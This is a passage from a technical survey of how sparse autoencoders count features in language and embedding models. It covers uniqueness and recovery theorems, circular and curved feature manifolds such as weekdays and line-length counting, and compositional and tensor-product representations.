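The uniqueness theorem adds a richness condition. For every set of k features, the combinations of values they take when active must not all fit into a finite number of subspaces with fewer than k dimensions. For example, when k is 2, the paired values of "French" and "about horses" must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. With this condition, the theorem also rules out any exact description that uses fewer features per input, in addition to the competing descriptions mentioned earlier.

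The proof is easiest to picture when k is 2 and another dictionary has the same size and sparsity. Richness implies that the plane through $a_1$ and $a_2$ also passes through two of the other dictionary's directions, as does the plane through $a_1$ and $a_3$. These planes meet along $a_1$. Two planes of this kind can meet only along one of the other dictionary's directions, so that dictionary must contain $a_1$ too.

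The theorem is better understood as describing an ideal case, because a model that accepts only texts of limited length never strictly meets the richness condition when k is at least 2. Such a model has finitely many possible texts and therefore finitely many lists of values, each of which lies on a line. The proof requires only that the lists be too varied for the other dictionary's combinations of directions to cover them, but the number of combinations is enormous. Some features also cannot occur together, such as "entirely in French" and "entirely in German".

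A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(N) be the sum of these fractions over all features except the N most common. A dictionary of size N whose error is close to the best possible then contains a good match for every feature with

$$p_i \geq C\,T(N)$$

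where C doesn't depend on N or m. As N grows, T(N) shrinks, so the guaranteed matches extend further down the list of features from the most common. The dictionary must allow the right number of active latents, and no feature may be almost always accompanied by another particular feature.

Peng and colleagues use an analogy to explain why a small dictionary wouldn't save room by merging features. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent a single word for the two, but would then need another word for a tree without a sidewalk, and so would have saved nothing.

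The guarantee covers few features. If the nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with α above 1, the number of features covered is proportional to $N^{1-1/\alpha}$. For α = 2 and N = 131,072, that is about 360 if all constants are set to one. SAEs recovered far more in the paper's simulations.

Hierarchies break the rule about accompanying features, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". A third theorem covers families of one parent and two children. It guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs, but it can't guarantee their directions, because for any λ

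$$z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1)$$

The right-hand side uses a different direction for the child, with parent and child active on the same inputs as before.

### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from these theorems. Many latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. And large enough SAEs should contain both parents and children, even if medium-sized ones lose the parents.

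They tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. One was Google's Gemini Embedding 2, and the other was Nemotron, which is based on Llama. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. A match again required a cosine of at least 0.7, but only between directions. For Gemini, they also repeated the training at three sizes with a different seed:

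| N | Active latents | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

For Nemotron, 69% of the latents at size 4,096 had matches in all five larger SAEs. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

At 32,768 latents, agreement between seeds was 54%, not much above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found with a stricter criterion. The two papers frame similar results in opposite ways. As dictionaries grow, the percentage of latents that match falls, but the number that match rises from hundreds to many thousands. This fits the idea that larger SAEs keep the common features and add rare ones less reliably. The number of matching latents shows no sign of levelling off in this range, so it doesn't give a total feature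 count either.

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five datasets. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of datasets. At most 15% of principal components, the orthogonal directions along which data vary most, matched, and the share was usually close to zero. But only two of the ten pairs had no texts in common. Principal components are also a weak baseline, since each one depends on all the others.

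For the third prediction, they looked for latents that matched first letters and two-letter prefixes, countries and continents, and groups of species. Average recovery was best at the two largest sizes for every level of each hierarchy. In the Gemini SAEs, for example, a broad latent for words beginning with "a" was lost at one size and reappeared at a larger one. With 512 latents, a single latent was active on nearly all of the test words. With 2,048, the corresponding latent was active on only 24% of words beginning with "ab", because that prefix now had its own latent. With 131,072, a broad latent was again active on at least 93% of words with each of the four prefixes examined, and the prefixes also had separate latents.

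However, the parent did not disappear when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. They accept that too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting, which fits the toy results on L0. The parent may therefore have returned in larger SAEs because L0 was higher, not because the dictionary was larger.

### What the persistent latents could be

The persistence of so many latents is evidence against the view that SAEs divide up activations arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence that the latents correspond to basic features, partly because mixtures of features can also pass the threshold. An absorbed dog latent, with direction $a_1 + a_2$, has a cosine of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ with both "animal" and "dog", so it counts as a match for either. In the real SAEs, the latent for "ab" at size 2,048 was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction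 plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, so it would count as persistent even though it had absorbed part of its parent.

Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be at right angles to each other. Peng and colleagues matched each small SAE separately with every larger one, so the latents that match a persistent latent may differ considerably from one another. When they repeated the tests using correlations between latent values instead of directions, 60% (Gemini) and 66% (Nemotron) of the latents at size 4,096 still persisted, so the lenient threshold is unlikely to explain the whole result.

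The unmatched latents are harder to interpret. The theory can explain them as rare features or as "molecules", which are latents that combine several basic features. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues broke it down into latents from the largest SAE, which they treated as stand-ins for basic features. But the largest SAE may contain molecules too. Without an independent way to tell a molecule from a basic feature, the theory can explain almost any unmatched latent.

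It is also unclear whether the results carry over to models that generate text. An embedding model summarises a whole text in one vector, while a layer of a generative model must also track grammar and prepare the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such layers next. The 30% agreement for Llama 3 8B isn't encouraging, although under the theory, low agreement at large sizes is partly due to the wrong L0. Another useful control would be to train the same SAEs on an embedding model with random weights. If their latents persisted equally often, persistence would come mainly from the texts rather than from what the model had learned.

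Even a well-trained model could produce persistent latents without having a separate direction for each concept. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out a model that builds each animal from attributes, as in the earlier zebra example. Training on similar texts would push every SAE to merge the attributes of a common animal into one latent, so a zebra latent could reappear across seeds, datasets and many dictionary sizes. Repeated counts could then agree closely on the number of animals without showing that the model builds them all from a few attributes.

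## Features that are not single directions

A researcher can also count one feature many times when it spans more than one direction. For example, the days of the week could lie in order around a circle in a plane of activation space. An SAE has to reconstruct that circle from individual directions, and it might use four latents or several dozen, depending on its sparsity and the error it is allowed.

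### When a plane holds one feature

Any two features together occupy a plane, so a two-dimensional feature has to be more than a pair of ordinary ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define the difference statistically. They treat a feature as a function f that gives r numbers for every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of these numbers separates them into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

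- a and b are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other (f is separable);
- b is zero on some fraction of the inputs, and the remaining inputs form a separate group (f is a mixture).

The latitude and longitude of places could be separable. Dog breeds that each have their own direction form a mixture, because most of the coordinates are zero for any one breed. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, so the feature isn't separable, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points, so it isn't a mixture.

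The strict definition gives odd results for features with only a few values. Four equally common seasons, evenly spaced on a circle, form a square. Along its sides the two coordinates are independent, so the seasons reduce to two yes-or-no features. With seven days, a line through two of the points contains 2/7 of the inputs, which makes the week a mixture. Real activations are also too noisy to meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores that measure how reducible a feature is:

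$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\; P\left(|\langle v, f\rangle + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{E[(\langle v, f\rangle + c)^2]}\right)$$

I(a; b) is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one part by knowing the other. S is its lowest value over all rotations. M is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band, with ε set to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. A perfect circle has an M of about 0.22, and seven evenly spaced points have an M of 0.29.

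Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents whose directions had high cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and computed both scores on planes through the rebuilt vectors. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they found circles for days and months. On one plane, the GPT-2 days had an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475. These scores are far from those of a clean circle, but typical groups scored worse on both.

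When the researchers combined the scores by multiplying S by 1 − M, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2. Months fell to 105th when they combined the scores another way. They had already picked out all three groups by eye, so the scores are more useful for checking a suspected feature than for finding new ones. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. It doesn't require the network to use the feature as a unit.

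### Arithmetic on a circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months. The numbers of correct answers were:

| Model | Days (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. A circle in the activations is therefore not evidence that a model computes with it. For the two models that could do the task, the researchers intervened as follows:

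1. Record activation vectors at the word for the starting day, and reduce them to their five main principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a circle, with day number α at the angle 2πα/7.
3. On each prompt, move the point on the circle to a different day and replace everything outside this plane with its average over all prompts.
4. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from the original answer to the answer for the new day.

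In early layers, moving the point to the new day's position on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about that day. When the researchers moved the point elsewhere in the plane, including well inside the circle, Mistral's answer changed with the point's angle.

Intervening on the plane found through SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it changed the average difference between the two answers' scores to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the prompts (lower is better). At layer 6, the same SAE plane gave −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect, so the SAE plane is probably closer to what the model uses across layers.

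These experiments are strong evidence that the models read the starting day from its position in a plane, but they don't settle how many features to count. One researcher could count two features, because the horizontal and vertical coordinates are each linearly readable. Another could count a single two-dimensional feature, and a third could count seven directions, one per day.

### Counting characters in a line

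A feature manifold is a curve or surface along which a feature's value varies. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026; first published online in October 2025) examines one in unusual detail. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not the visual layout, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

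The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then searched the 10 million latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, and found ten that responded to position in the line. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from 45 to 65. The ranges were wider later in the line, and two latents were active at most positions.

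Next, they averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve somewhat like a helix, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks. A linear probe could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone who relied on linear probing might have concluded that a single direction represented the count.

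Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would work badly. First, keeping 150 counts distinguishable along one direction would require very long vectors for the high counts, while a curve can separate them using vectors of similar length. Second, a curve can be rotated, and the model uses this to detect the end of a line. It represents line width on a second curve, and certain attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, matching counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Inside the head, the cosine between each count and that slightly larger width is nearly 1, so the head responds when the line is almost full.

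The researchers used two interventions to test whether the six-dimensional subspace matters. They first set it to zero in one early layer, which greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. They then took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. Making this replacement only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

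This representation could count as one feature, six dimensions or ten latents. The number of latents also depends on the dictionary, since some of them split further by line width in other dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on interpretation. They could avoid it here because they knew which quantity to look for, but identifying that quantity is much harder for concepts that are not easily put on a scale.

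Automatic descriptions may not show that such latents belong together. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar hill-shaped position latents in open models, but the latents' automatic descriptions often omitted their role in counting.

### How many latents a circle takes

Suppose a feature's values form a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n latents with directions evenly spaced around it but may use only one per input. The worst-placed point lies halfway between two directions, at an angle of π/n from each. The best the latent can do is take the value cos(π/n), which leaves an error of

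$$\sin\frac{\pi}{n} \approx \frac{\pi}{n}$$

Even spacing gives the smallest worst-case error, because uneven spacing would leave a wider gap somewhere. It takes 32 latents to keep that error below 0.1 and 315 to keep it below 0.01.

If two latents are allowed to be active together, the error can be zero. Any point on the circle is cos θ times a horizontal direction plus sin θ times a vertical one. SAE latents can't be negative, so an SAE can use four latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis, with at most two active at a time.

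An L1 penalty still rewards extra latents after reconstruction is perfect. With n evenly spaced directions, and the two nearest ones active, exact reconstruction takes an average total latent value of

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24, so the penalty keeps falling although the circle never changes.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove general versions of both results. Take a feature that occupies r dimensions and has length t, and an SAE that may use at most k latents for it, with k below r. To keep the error below a sufficiently small ε, the number of latents devoted to the feature must be at least

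$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(r-k)/k}$$

where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, as in the calculation above. For a six-dimensional feature with two active latents it is 2, so reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many latents. Once k reaches r, the SAE needs only r directions if values can have either sign. Their second result is that under an L1 penalty that isn't too strong, adding a new direction inside the feature's subspace lowers the best achievable loss even when the existing directions already span it. This result doesn't cover TopK.

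The first bound assumes that the feature's values fill a patch of the sphere of radius t in its r dimensions. The character-count curve is instead a thin line through six dimensions, which is why ten latents with two or three active at a time could follow it so closely. The number of latents a feature takes therefore depends on its shape as well as the number of dimensions it occupies.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested TopK SAEs on synthetic features with known subspaces. They counted the latents that made up 90% of a feature's reconstruction. When they halved the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from about 32 to 647, while the count for four-dimensional features stayed near 8. Reconstruction also got worse.

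### Counting groups of latents

The obvious remedy is to make each unit a subspace instead of a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE replaces single latents with groups of directions and keeps only the few groups that respond most strongly to each input. The sparsity limit applies to the number of groups, so a group can use all its directions at once. An added penalty discourages groups from using unnecessary dimensions.

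An experiment on GPT-2 compared 4,096 groups of six directions with standard SAEs of 24,576 latents. For families such as weekdays, colours and countries, the groups had an average absorption rate of 24%, compared with 46% for the best standard method. A single group predicted which member of a family was present with 86% accuracy, while up to six latents from the best standard SAE reached 69%. Reconstruction was slightly worse with the groups, and automatic descriptions predicted their activity less well than that of single latents.

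The number of groups is not a feature count either. The researchers chose the group size, and when they reduced it from six to two, family absorption rose to 43%. One of the GPT-2 groups responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the subspace. Someone could count that group as one time feature or as four features that the SAE combined.

### What SAEs do with real manifolds

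*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, the same small group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold and spans it. In shattering, different latents cover different parts, with little overlap. In dilution, which lies between the two, many partly redundant latents are active in overlapping regions.

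In one study, researchers trained five types of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as dates, colours, ages and temperatures. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the concept's manifold the selected latents explained. This amount kept increasing well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, which points to dilution. When the concept was calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that were active for years with the same last digit and others that were active for years in the same decade.

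To count such a group as one feature, a researcher has to know which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed on their manifolds, because latents for distant parts of a curve can point in unrelated directions. Statistics on which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked much better, but the comparison used only three latents from each of three manifolds. A member of Engels's team said in an online discussion that grouping by shared activity had produced no interesting clusters, while grouping by direction had revealed the circles. No method so far seems reliable enough to merge latents across a whole dictionary.

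Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that manifolds explain why SAEs with different seeds disagree, since many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. A circle isn't enough to explain the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose measured. If two SAEs each place four or more evenly spaced directions around the same circle, every direction in one lies within 45 degrees of a counterpart in the other, which passes the cosine threshold of 0.7. Manifolds with more dimensions allow more disagreement and might explain part of the result.

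### Whether common manifolds crowd out rare features

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so each extra latent on a common manifold is one fewer for something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. If feature i is active with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, training minimises

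$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with } \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature when it is active. A feature with a single direction and a constant value gains nothing from a second latent. If all features are like this, the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the N most common features, and N latents find N features.

Now suppose the most common feature is a manifold whose loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the frequencies of the others fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The optimal dictionary keeps adding latents to the manifold until another one there would help no more than a latent for the next rarest feature. Leaving out constants common to both sides, this point is where

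$$\beta n^{-(1+\beta)} = i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

If β is well below α, nearly all the latents in a large dictionary go to the manifold, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary of 100 million latents finds about 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues' simulation gave the same figure for a β much smaller than α. A count of live latents would be about thirty times the number of features found, and would still miss rare features that an SAE of this size could have represented.

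The model assumes that every latent serves one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Absorption and superposition both contradict these assumptions, so the model is mainly useful for identifying what would have to be true for common manifolds to cause this problem.

The evidence is mixed on whether SAEs use large numbers of latents to represent a single manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, extra latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens, and on some other shapes this could continue into the thousands. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping much earlier. The radius of the circles in GPT-2 also varies, depending on how strongly the group is active, so they may be less of a problem than ideal circles. In Mistral, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE latents for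 their responses to the names of months. That is a lot of redundancy for twelve months, but 77 is far below the 97 million latents that the simulated manifold took.

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows α or β for a real network. Existing scaling results can't settle it because, in their model, the total loss falls with whichever exponent is smaller, so an observed power law is compatible with either case. The frequency of the rarest concept with its own latent also depends on the smaller exponent. A better test would take concepts of similar frequency and check whether a growing dictionary adds latents to known manifolds faster than it adds them for missing concepts.

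### Circles from words that occur together

A circle can also appear when every point on it is a separate feature. January occurs in text with December and February more often than with August. Prieto and colleagues found that the month columns in their word-occurrence data form a circle when projected onto their top two principal components, before any network is involved. The month directions in their autoencoder also formed a circle at a width of 1,000.

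Overlap between the months does little harm. A linear decoder recovered each month with an R² of 0.98, although none of the twelve directions was at right angles to all the others. For rarer words, overlap can be essential. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the R² for "Beatles" on real text was above 0.5 because the surnames of the band's members helped to raise its reconstructed value. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contained "Beatles". When those words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false signal for it.

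Training with a penalty on large weights favours such arrangements. If m features keep separate directions of length 1, the squared lengths add up to m. If the network instead projects the data onto its d main principal components, the sum is only d. With 10,000 words and a width of 1,000, the second solution reduces the weight penalty to a tenth, and it loses little information if most of the variation lies in those components.

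The arrangement also depends on the network's width. The ReLU autoencoder trained on twelve synthetic features correlated in a cycle arranged them in a circle at widths below 6, in antipodal pairs at widths from 6 to 10, and in separate orthogonal directions at width 12. In the word experiments, the months lost their circular order at a smaller width than Roman numerals did. A network may therefore use a circle or cluster to fit features into a limited width, and a wider network may represent the same concept without one.

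Prieto and colleagues contrast this with what they call value coding, in which a network stores a number because it needs the number for a computation. They trained a small network to determine the direction from one US city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities tended to occur together. The network still learned a map, and linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those two.

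The two explanations imply different feature counts. A circle of months represents twelve features with overlapping directions if it comes from co-occurrence, but only two coordinates if the network stores a position in the year, with the months as points where the data fall. To distinguish these cases, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. Both explanations may be true for days of the week in language models. Co-occurrence could have produced the circle in GPT-2, which can't use it for arithmetic, while Mistral does use position on the circle. Mistral also places phrases such as "very late on Monday" between Monday and Tuesday, as expected if it stores time as a continuous quantity.

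### Whether superposition explains the arrangement

Jake Mendel of Apollo Research argued in 2024 that superposition leaves out much of what matters about SAE directions. Suppose someone has a perfect SAE, with an accurate description of every latent and no reconstruction error. They tell a colleague what each latent means and when it is active, and add that the directions are otherwise just a large, nearly orthogonal set. The colleague builds a new activation space from random directions that fit this description, which the packing results show is possible. Mendel claims that the rest of the network could not use the new space as well as the original, because the placement of the directions carries information.

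The days of the week are Mendel's clearest example. Their seven directions lie close together, but it matters more that they are in order. Two-dimensional maps of SAE directions also show related latents in elaborate clusters, and feature splitting tends to produce latents with similar directions. Mendel argued that such maps should look like random noise if the descriptions had explained everything important. A full table of the directions would reproduce the space, but he did not think it would explain the space, just as a list of a network's weights does not explain the network.

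Mendel suggested that researchers might find only separate explanations for separate shapes, a general theory of where features are placed that supplements superposition, or a new theory that replaces it. He thought the third outcome more likely than the second. As a possible example of the third, he described a space in which distance reflects similarity of meaning. Sentences about boats would form a cluster in this space, and an SAE might find a boat latent, but the cluster would result from how the space is organised and would not be one of its basic parts.

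A commenter who agreed with Mendel pointed out that calling the structure "just" correlation between features concedes too much, because the inner products of all pairs of directions determine the whole arrangement except for an overall rotation. A theory that takes these inner products as given assumes what it was meant to explain. The commenter understood superposition as a narrower claim, that the total interference a feature receives matters but not which features it comes from. The circles and clusters are good evidence against that claim.

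Co-occurrence in the data would be a better starting point, because researchers can measure it without looking at the network. Prieto and colleagues later showed experimentally that co-occurrence, a narrow layer and a penalty on weights are enough to produce clusters and an ordered circle. This explanation is the kind of theory Mendel hoped for under his second outcome. It accounts for the months in a one-layer autoencoder, but not for the map of cities, where the computation determined the arrangement and co-occurrence played no part.

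Engels's team replied by addressing how common such shapes are. Of the roughly 2,000 groups of latents they had inspected in Mistral, only the days and months had clearly interesting geometry. Another commenter answered that people looking at two-dimensional slices will mostly notice two-dimensional shapes, and the team acknowledged that its methods or its SAEs might be too limited. Bhalla and colleagues have since reported smooth curves for many more concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they chose concepts that vary along a scale, so their results don't show how common manifolds are among everything a model represents.

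Mendel is right that a list of latents with descriptions omits real structure. Interventions show that a model uses this structure for the days of the week, but whether models do so for most features is unknown. Clusters in a map are weaker evidence than the weekday experiments, because they don't show that any later layer uses the arrangement.

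## Representations composed from shared parts

A list of feature directions can also hide that they are all sums of a much smaller set. In an earlier example, ten yes-or-no attributes distinguished 1,024 animals. Five attributes, such as size and colour, with ten possible values each can distinguish 100,000 objects. If each value has its own direction, there are only 50 of these, and each object's direction can be the sum of five of them.

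An encoding like this is structured, meaning its directions are built from shared parts and some can be predicted from others. In an unstructured encoding, knowing 99,999 of the directions would not help predict the last one.

### Animals and their attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on the compressed-computation experiments described earlier, argues that a network may use the parts and the combinations at the same time. He imagines a model with directions for a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional subspace. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same subspace, so "elephant" is both a direction and a setting of the fifty attributes. Some circuits (groups of weights that carry out one computation) read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read attributes, and one of these might connect furry animals with allergies. The model might also use its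 size direction for houses and economies.

Let $a_i$ and $z_i$ be the direction and value of animal i, and let $u_j$ and $y_j$ be those of attribute j. Either set is enough to describe the animal part of the activation vector:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} z_i a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} y_j u_j$$

A dictionary of all 1,050 directions can't use all of these values, because the two sums would add up to 2h instead of h. Halving every value corrects the total, but then a circuit that reads the elephant direction seems to get half its input from the elephant latent and half from fifty attributes. If the dictionary contains only animals, a circuit that reads size seems to have a thousand small inputs, and if it contains only attributes, every fact about elephants depends on fifty inputs. Bushnaq concludes that no single dictionary matches the features this model uses, even though each feature is a number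 that can be read linearly.

Other researchers objected that such a model has no real notion of an elephant. If it represents an elephant only by its attributes, it can't distinguish a small, pink, furry elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. They argued that the model needs a label direction, which marks something as an elephant whatever it looks like. One of them imagined further training that taught the model how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. Old and new circuits for elephants would both use the label if there were one; otherwise, the old circuits would use the old attributes and the new circuits would use a longer list.

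Bushnaq replied that the model can add "tiny" to "elephant" like any other two features. Circuits for elephant facts would still respond, with an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ because the directions overlap. He also proposed a version in which the animals occupy 100 dimensions, with 50 for attributes and 50 for labels, where each animal's label is a random direction. If the dictionary consists of these labels and attributes, a circuit that reads only the elephant label has one input, but a circuit that reads the whole elephant direction has 51, the label and the 50 attributes. Labels therefore solve the pink elephant problem, but they don't make one dictionary suitable for every circuit.

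The example is hypothetical, and nobody knows how often circuits in the same layer of a real model divide up its activations differently. If this is common, the number of features in Bushnaq's model could reasonably be 50, 1,000 or 1,050. An SAE would probably find the thousand animals, because a text about one animal then needs one active latent instead of fifty. Bushnaq suggests first splitting the network's weights into simple circuits, then looking at which directions each circuit reads from and writes to.

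### The binding problem

Adding up parts fails when an input contains two objects. Suppose a layer has directions for red, blue, square and circle. A text about a red square and a blue circle gives

$$a_{\text{red}} + a_{\text{square}} + a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{circle}}$$

and so does a text about a blue square and a red circle. No decoder can recover which colour goes with which shape. This is the binding problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks are inherently limited in expressing such relations. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey the ways around it that researchers have proposed since.

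A network could give every combination of parts its own direction. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, reject this for language on two grounds. The more serious is that separate directions would not capture that "chef" is the same word as a subject and as an object, so the network would have to learn about each use from its own examples. They also object that a direction for every pair of a grammatical position and a word that could fill it would require far too many concepts, but the number may not be the real problem. With 50,000 words and 100 positions there are five million pairs, while random packing guarantees about ten billion directions in a layer of width 4,096 if overlaps of up to 0.15 are acceptable.

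### Tensor product representations

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a systematic solution that separates roles from the fillers that occupy them. In the example, the shapes can be the roles and the colours can be the fillers. Each role and each filler has a vector. Binding a filler f to a role r means multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a table of numbers, $f \otimes r$. Adding the tables for all the pairs in a scene gives its tensor product representation.

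Let red be (1, 2), blue (3, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0.6, 0.8). A red square and a blue circle give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.8 & 2.4\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.8 & 2.4\\ 2.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

A blue square and a red circle give a different table, with rows (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6).

Multiplying the table by the square's unbinding vector gives the square's colour. This vector has an inner product of 1 with the square's role vector and 0 with the circle's. Here it is (1, −0.75), which gives (2.8 − 1.8, 2.6 − 0.6) = (1, 2), or red. The circle's unbinding vector, (0, 1.25), gives (3, 1), or blue. Zhang and McCoy note that unbinding vectors always exist if the role vectors are linearly independent.

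Interference returns when the unbinding vector is imperfect. Reading the table with the square's own role vector, (1, 0), gives (2.8, 2.6), which is red plus 0.6 times blue. For a table T and a reading vector $u_j$ whose inner product with $r_j$ is 1, the result is

$$T u_j = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \langle r_i, u_j\rangle f_i$$

This has the same form as the equation for reading a single feature, except that whole filler vectors leak into the answer instead of single numbers. A third shape would make some leakage unavoidable, because three role vectors in two dimensions can't be linearly independent. If the role vectors are 120 degrees apart, a scene with three red shapes gives a table of zeros.

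A network can store a table in an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, by listing the table's entries or applying any fixed linear map to them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) studies these linearly transformed representations, using examples such as the number 3 in the role of numerator.

A layer of width 4,096 has room for a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. Suppose it uses 1,000 random fillers and 1,000 random roles, each a vector of length 1 in 64 dimensions. These 2,000 vectors determine a million directions, one for each pair. The overlap of two such directions is

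$$\langle f \otimes r,\; f' \otimes r'\rangle = \langle f, f'\rangle\,\langle r, r'\rangle$$

If two pairs share neither a role nor a filler, their overlap is typically 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, the same as for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If they share one of the two, it is typically 1/8, but only about one in 500 comparisons is of this kind. The root-mean-square overlap is therefore 0.0166, compared with 0.0156 for a million unrelated directions, a difference that someone measuring only the average overlap would hardly notice.

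### Duplicate vectors and hidden relations

Wattenberg and Viégas think that transformers are more likely to use a simpler kind of binding, because attention layers already do something close to it. The network represents an ordered pair of vectors x and y as

$$x + Ay$$

where A is a fixed matrix. If A is a random rotation and v is the vector for "duck", a duck in second place contributes Av, which is nearly at right angles to v. A duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck then give different sums.

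Wattenberg and Viégas warn that an SAE trained on such sums would probably find both v and Av. They call the extra vectors echo features. For m concepts, the dictionary would contain 2m latents for pairs and 3m for lists of three. Tensor products could create up to m² directions, so 10,000 concepts could produce 100 million directions. They see a possible example in an early Anthropic dictionary, which had one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry.

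Wattenberg and Viégas describe echo features as a kind of false positive, which seems too harsh when the network has a use for both vectors. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to the current word's activation vector. "This word is toxic" and "the previous word was toxic" are different properties of the text, so counting both is reasonable. But the count doesn't show that a single matrix predicts half of the listed features from the other half. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for such matrices in real dictionaries.

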